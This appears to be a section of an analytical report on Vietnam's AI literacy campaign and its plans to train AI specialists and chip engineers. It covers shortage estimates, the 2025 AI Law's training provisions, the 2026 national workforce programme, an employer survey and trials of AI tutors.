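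A skill that doesn't change can be tested clearly. You can find out whether someone can read by handing them an unfamiliar page, and the same page would work just as well ten years later. A 2024 test of AI skills might have covered how to word a question to a chatbot, which matters less once a program can ask for missing details or carry out a whole task by itself. A certificate in VNeID with no expiry date could therefore mean very little within two or three years.

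But the contrast between the two skills is easy to overstate. In 1957, twelve years after the first campaign began, the government was still issuing orders to stop people from slipping back into illiteracy. Reading doesn't change, but people who have nothing to read lose the skill. And some parts of AI literacy should last, such as checking an important claim against another source, keeping passwords and identity papers out of a chat window, and being suspicious of a familiar voice that asks for money. If the movement concentrated on these habits and treated particular tools as examples, Hung's comparison with 1945 would be much more convincing.

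The older campaign also had the advantage that anyone who could read well could teach reading. The volunteers who teach AI today are often only slightly ahead of their pupils, and their knowledge goes out of date. Cao Duc's officials wrote that some team members had no thorough training in how to guide people, and that most of the support staff had other jobs. The commission asked the science ministry, by then under Hung's successor, to organise regular training for these helpers.

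### The worry about overuse

On 17 November 2025, as the National Assembly's Standing Committee debated the draft AI Law, Assembly vice-chairman Tran Quang Phuong warned that overusing AI tools could affect people's thinking, especially children's. Việt Nam News' *NA Standing Committee debates draft Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes no reply from Hung or anyone else.

Hung's principle that AI should support human thinking comes closest to an answer, but it is little help to a teacher whose pupils let a chatbot write their essays. The question will keep coming up because Chinh asked for AI in general education at the movement's launch.

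Phuong's concern also points to a weakness in the comparison with 1945. The literacy teachers wanted people to read as much as possible, but using AI well includes knowing when not to use it, for example when a child is supposed to be practising what the tool would do. The commission's preferred measure, how often people use digital services, makes sense for paying bills or booking a doctor. If the same measure were applied to AI, a pupil who never writes a sentence unaided would count as a success.

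## How did he want to train engineers and AI specialists?

Hung wanted universities to train engineers through research, in laboratories that the state would help fund. The chip industry needed people sooner than universities could produce them, so his ministry also wanted to retrain working engineers. Vietnam had no national programme for AI specialists when he left office, but the AI Law required one, and the government approved it four months later.

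### How large was the shortage?

In 2025 VietnamPlus reported that Vietnam had only 300 AI experts and was short 150,000 to 200,000 information and communications technology workers a year. It attributed the first figure to "a Google report", without giving a title or date, and it is unclear whether the second figure also came from Google. VietnamPlus did not define either figure or explain how it was calculated.

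The figure of 300 depends heavily on how "expert" is defined. Hanoi University of Science and Technology, the American chip company NVIDIA and Vietnam's National Innovation Centre have launched a Vietnam AI Academy, which planned to train at least 2,000 people in its first year, 6,000 in its second and 8,000 to 10,000 in its third. If everyone who finished such a course counted as an expert, this academy alone would increase the country's supply more than fiftyfold in three years. The 300 are therefore probably senior researchers, and the figure is of little use for estimating how many people can build an ordinary AI product.

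The estimated yearly gap is harder to believe. It equals about half of the 350,000 IT and electronics engineers that Hung's ministry counted in 2024. But Vietnam has some 74,000 technology firms, so the gap comes to two or three workers per firm, which does not sound extreme. The estimate probably covers everyone firms would like to hire, including technicians, and not only unfilled engineering posts.

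Nguyen Van Vu, who teaches at the University of Science in Ho Chi Minh City, told VietnamPlus that business demand for AI talent rises by 10% to 25% a year, while universities add only 5% to 10% more places. At those rates, demand would grow to between 1.6 and 3.1 times its present level over five years, and places to between 1.3 and 1.6 times. The gap could therefore stay about the same or widen a great deal. Vu also warned that graduates of new courses might struggle to find work if the teaching was poor. Engineering graduates can be unemployed even when a country is short of engineers, and admitting more students doesn't solve that problem.

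### Fifty thousand chip engineers

Hung's ministry set its best-known target for engineers in early 2024, when he was still information minister. Vietnam would need at least 50,000 chip engineers by 2030, ten times as many as it had, according to the British Council's *Viet Nam targets 50,000 semiconductor engineers* (2024). They would work mainly in design, packaging and testing, where Vietnam hoped to become a regional centre.

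Universities could not have met this target alone. Nguyen Kim Son, then education minister, expected them to admit over 1,000 students in chip design and 7,000 in related subjects the following year, and 20% to 30% more each year after that. If the first class entered in 2024 and took four years, three classes would finish by 2030, producing 29,000 to 32,000 graduates, only one in eight of them in chip design itself. Even if nobody dropped out and everybody went to work in chips, Vietnam would have at most 37,000 engineers, including the 5,000 it already had.

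The ministry proposed further training for the 350,000 engineers already at work, which it said would fill the gap faster. About one in 25 of them would have to move to chip work to supply the missing 13,000 to 16,000. This looks feasible, though each engineer who moves leaves a vacancy elsewhere. The target also depends on chip companies wanting 50,000 engineers in Vietnam by 2030, which a training plan cannot guarantee.

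Speaking at FPT on 15 February 2024, Hung cited yearly markets of about $60 billion for chip design, $600 billion for semiconductors as a whole and $3 trillion for electronics, as Báo Trà Vinh (2024) reported. He advised firms like FPT to consider all three. This was sensible advice for training too, because an engineer who learns only chip design is preparing for the smallest of these markets.

He also told FPT that Vietnamese people have a gift for mathematics, engineering and technology, which gives the country a large advantage. Nguyen Chi Dung, a deputy prime minister, similarly praised young people's passion for mathematics in August 2025, when the German software company SAP opened a laboratory in Ho Chi Minh City. Thu Ngân (2025) reports in *Talent pool prepared for sci-tech and innovation* that SAP's 220 new engineers had already delivered work for its global products. Their work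 is better evidence of talent than officials' praise, but a famous employer hiring 220 people can choose the best. Kiên Nguyễn of Gradion, a German consultancy, sees a skills mismatch as well as a shortage, because smart factories need engineers who also understand data and can make different systems work together.

### Laboratories as the way to better teaching

Hung wanted to improve university training, not only admit more students. In a speech in February 2025, he argued that universities train people better when they do research, and that good laboratories attract research. He therefore said the state should spend 5% of its budget for science, innovation and digital transformation on university laboratories for five years.

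VietnamPlus gave a similar diagnosis, reporting that courses at many universities were heavy on theory, laboratories were underdeveloped, powerful computers were scarce, and lecturers with practical project experience worked mostly at a few large institutions. Students who help run real experiments learn what to do when the textbook method fails, which is hard to teach in a lecture.

But about 150 universities and colleges teach information and communications technology, so sharing the 5% equally would give each only about 0.03% of the science budget. If it all went to the five universities that formed a group to train chip engineers, each would get 1%. Concentrating the money would probably produce better research, but it would not help most engineering students, who study elsewhere.

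Hung wanted to keep talented people in Vietnam by giving researchers 30% of the income from their commercialised work. This would help most in fields close to the market, such as software and chip design. It would offer little to lecturers whose research never sells or whose strength is teaching, and it may tempt some people to teach less. Scholarships and salaries reach more of the people universities need. Resolution 57 covered part of this with loans, scholarships and lower fees for able students in mathematics, physics and engineering, especially postgraduates.

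In June 2025 Hung said a high-quality workforce was crucial to progress, according to Thu Ngân, and his ministry planned to work out with local governments what training they needed. Viet Nam National University Ho Chi Minh City already had a programme to recruit 350 outstanding young scientists before 2030, and planned vocational courses in microelectronics, digital transformation and AI for 80,000 people.

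### What the laws provide

The National Assembly's AI Law (Quốc hội, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, 2025) turned some of this into legal duties. Most of its provisions on training are in Article 23. Schools must teach the basics of AI, computational thinking, digital skills and the ethics of technology as part of the compulsory curriculum. The state only "encourages" universities and vocational colleges, which train the engineers, to offer courses in AI and data science and to work with companies. Companies that take part in training receive incentives and must in return cooperate on applied research and practical work.

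Article 23 also commits the state to a national programme for the AI workforce, with scholarships, measures to attract experts, and support for lecturers, scientists and managers. Hung's ministry oversees AI policy as a whole, but the Assembly made the education ministry responsible for drafting this programme and the prime minister responsible for issuing it.

Several other articles touch on training:

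- Article 19 makes people one of the foundations of the national AI strategy, beside technology, infrastructure and data.
- Article 20 promises small firms and AI start-ups help with costs, training and finding customers.
- Article 22 sets up a National AI Development Fund, with the training and recruitment of AI specialists among its priorities.
- Article 24 gives members of recognised AI clusters, which are networks of companies, institutes and universities, support to join training programmes.
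- Article 25 offers start-ups and smaller firms free training and advice. It appears next to help with safety assessments, so much of it will probably concern how to comply with the law.

None of these articles sets an amount for training or reserves a 5% share for university laboratories. Article 24 mentions laboratories, but these are for the clusters, and the state wants to attract investors to build them. Article 16 may do more for students because it commits the state to providing shared computing power and data for research as a public service, which universities without powerful computers could use. None of the training clauses gives workers who lose their jobs to AI a right to retraining.

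Article 33 of the AI Law also repealed the fourth chapter and four smaller provisions of an earlier 2025 law, the Digital Technology Industry Law. The rest of that law still matters to AI specialists because Article 20 of the AI Law entitles people and organisations in the field to the highest incentives available under it and several related laws.

### The programme approved after he left

On 11 August 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Le Tien Chau signed Decision 1528, which approved the national programme. Bạch Dương (2026) reports in *Vietnam targets 10,000 highly skilled AI professionals by 2030* that the country aims to have 10,000 highly qualified AI professionals by that year, at least 1,500 of them able to research and master core AI technology. The programme also aims to train or retrain at least 50,000 people with university degrees to apply AI in key sectors. This group is separate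 from the 50,000 chip engineers planned in 2024. The broadest target, 10 million workers with basic AI skills, overlaps with the popular digital literacy movement.

People Matters' *Vietnam targets 10 million workers with basic AI skills training by 2030* lists further goals for education and government. Vietnam aims to give age-appropriate AI lessons to at least 80% of secondary and pre-university students, and to teach AI to all students in higher education and at least 90% of public employees. Everyone who works in education is to receive some AI training, and at least 100,000 teachers, lecturers and administrators are to receive advanced training.

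Much of the programme continues Hung's approach. It combines basic skills for nearly everyone with a small elite that masters the technology, and the government promises the same results he did, higher productivity and national competitiveness. The government also wants advanced training centres and research groups, which are similar to the laboratories he argued for. The newer parts are a separate target for each skill level and a large target for teachers. Vu Manh Cuong of NVIDIA Vietnam had urged the country to train the trainers first, and the teacher target may be the most useful part of the plan because Vietnam's experienced lecturers are concentrated in a few universities.

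Training 50,000 graduates nationwide in a little over four years is a modest target, since Viet Nam National University Ho Chi Minh City alone produces nearly 20,000 graduates a year in all subjects. The target of 1,500 core specialists is much harder. A doctorate takes three to five years, so anyone counted towards it by 2030 must already be in training or come from abroad. If Google's 300 experts were specialists of this kind, Vietnam would need five times as many.

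### What employers think of graduates

The programme's targets mostly measure how many people are trained, which could be misleading, as a survey published in October 2026 suggests. Pearson, an education company, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells cloud computing and AI, questioned 402 people in Vietnam. According to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam faces AI skills gap despite strong university investment* (2026), 96% of university leaders said their institutions were investing in AI, and over 52% of students rated their own readiness to work with it at least 8 out of 10. But only 15% of employers rated recent graduates as "excellent" across eight areas, from technical knowledge to communication.

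The two companies ran the study themselves, and both sell things that universities might buy to close such a gap. The sample was also small, with 51 employers, so the 15% is about eight of them. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the true share could be from about 5% to 25%. The comparison is also a little unfair, because a student who picks 8 out of 10 is claiming to be good, not necessarily excellent.

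Forty-three percent of the Vietnamese employers mentioned poor AI habits, such as relying too much on the tool and failing to check facts, and 37% mentioned a lack of practical experience. Only 8%, or about four employers, thought graduates were excellent at judging AI output critically. Hung's laboratories would address the lack of experience, but checking is harder to improve with a certificate course. The problem is not limited to Vietnam. Across the six countries in the study, 53% of employers said they struggled to find graduates with the AI skills they needed.

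### Training engineers when AI writes the code

All the estimates of how many engineers Vietnam needs depend on how much work one engineer can do, and AI is changing that quickly. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, describes how GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, used AI to rebuild a system in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer, supported by a team, led most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

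This could strongly affect Vietnam's technology industry, because companies such as FPT sell programming work to foreign clients. If clients need fewer programmers for each project, a yearly shortage of 150,000 workers could shrink or disappear without anyone being trained. But cheaper software might also lead people to order much more of it, which would sustain demand for engineers. Nobody knows which effect will be larger, and a target set in 2024 for 2030 can't account for either.

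It is clearer which skills will keep their value. Google DeepMind's AI wrote most of its production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Engineers who steer AI decide what to build and notice when the result is wrong. Laboratory research is decent practice for both, so this part of Hung's plan has held up better than the headcounts. But engineers have usually learned such judgement by writing simple code for a few years, which is the work AI takes over first.

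### Can AI train the AI workforce?

Hung suggested that AI could help solve the shortage by training AI specialists. This is an attractive idea for a country with too few good lecturers, and three randomised trials reported in 2026 give some evidence of whether it works.

The most encouraging trial comes from Sierra Leone. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor raised pupils' mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. That gain would move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile of the class. Stronger pupils gained the most. Google was testing its own product. Teachers led the sessions, so the trial does not show that AI can replace a missing teacher.

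Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy alone, mainly because pupils seldom used the tutor. In a trial at an American university, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors. They found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

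None of the trials took place in Vietnam or trained AI specialists, and two involved schoolchildren. The most relevant trial is the one with American university students, who are the closest match to Vietnam's future engineers. It had the worst result, although a different tutor or a different way of using it might do better. The Sierra Leone result fits Hung's idea best for the 1,500 core specialists, who will be strong students with good teachers. It is less encouraging for the many colleges where strong students and good teachers are scarce, which is where an AI teacher would be most useful.
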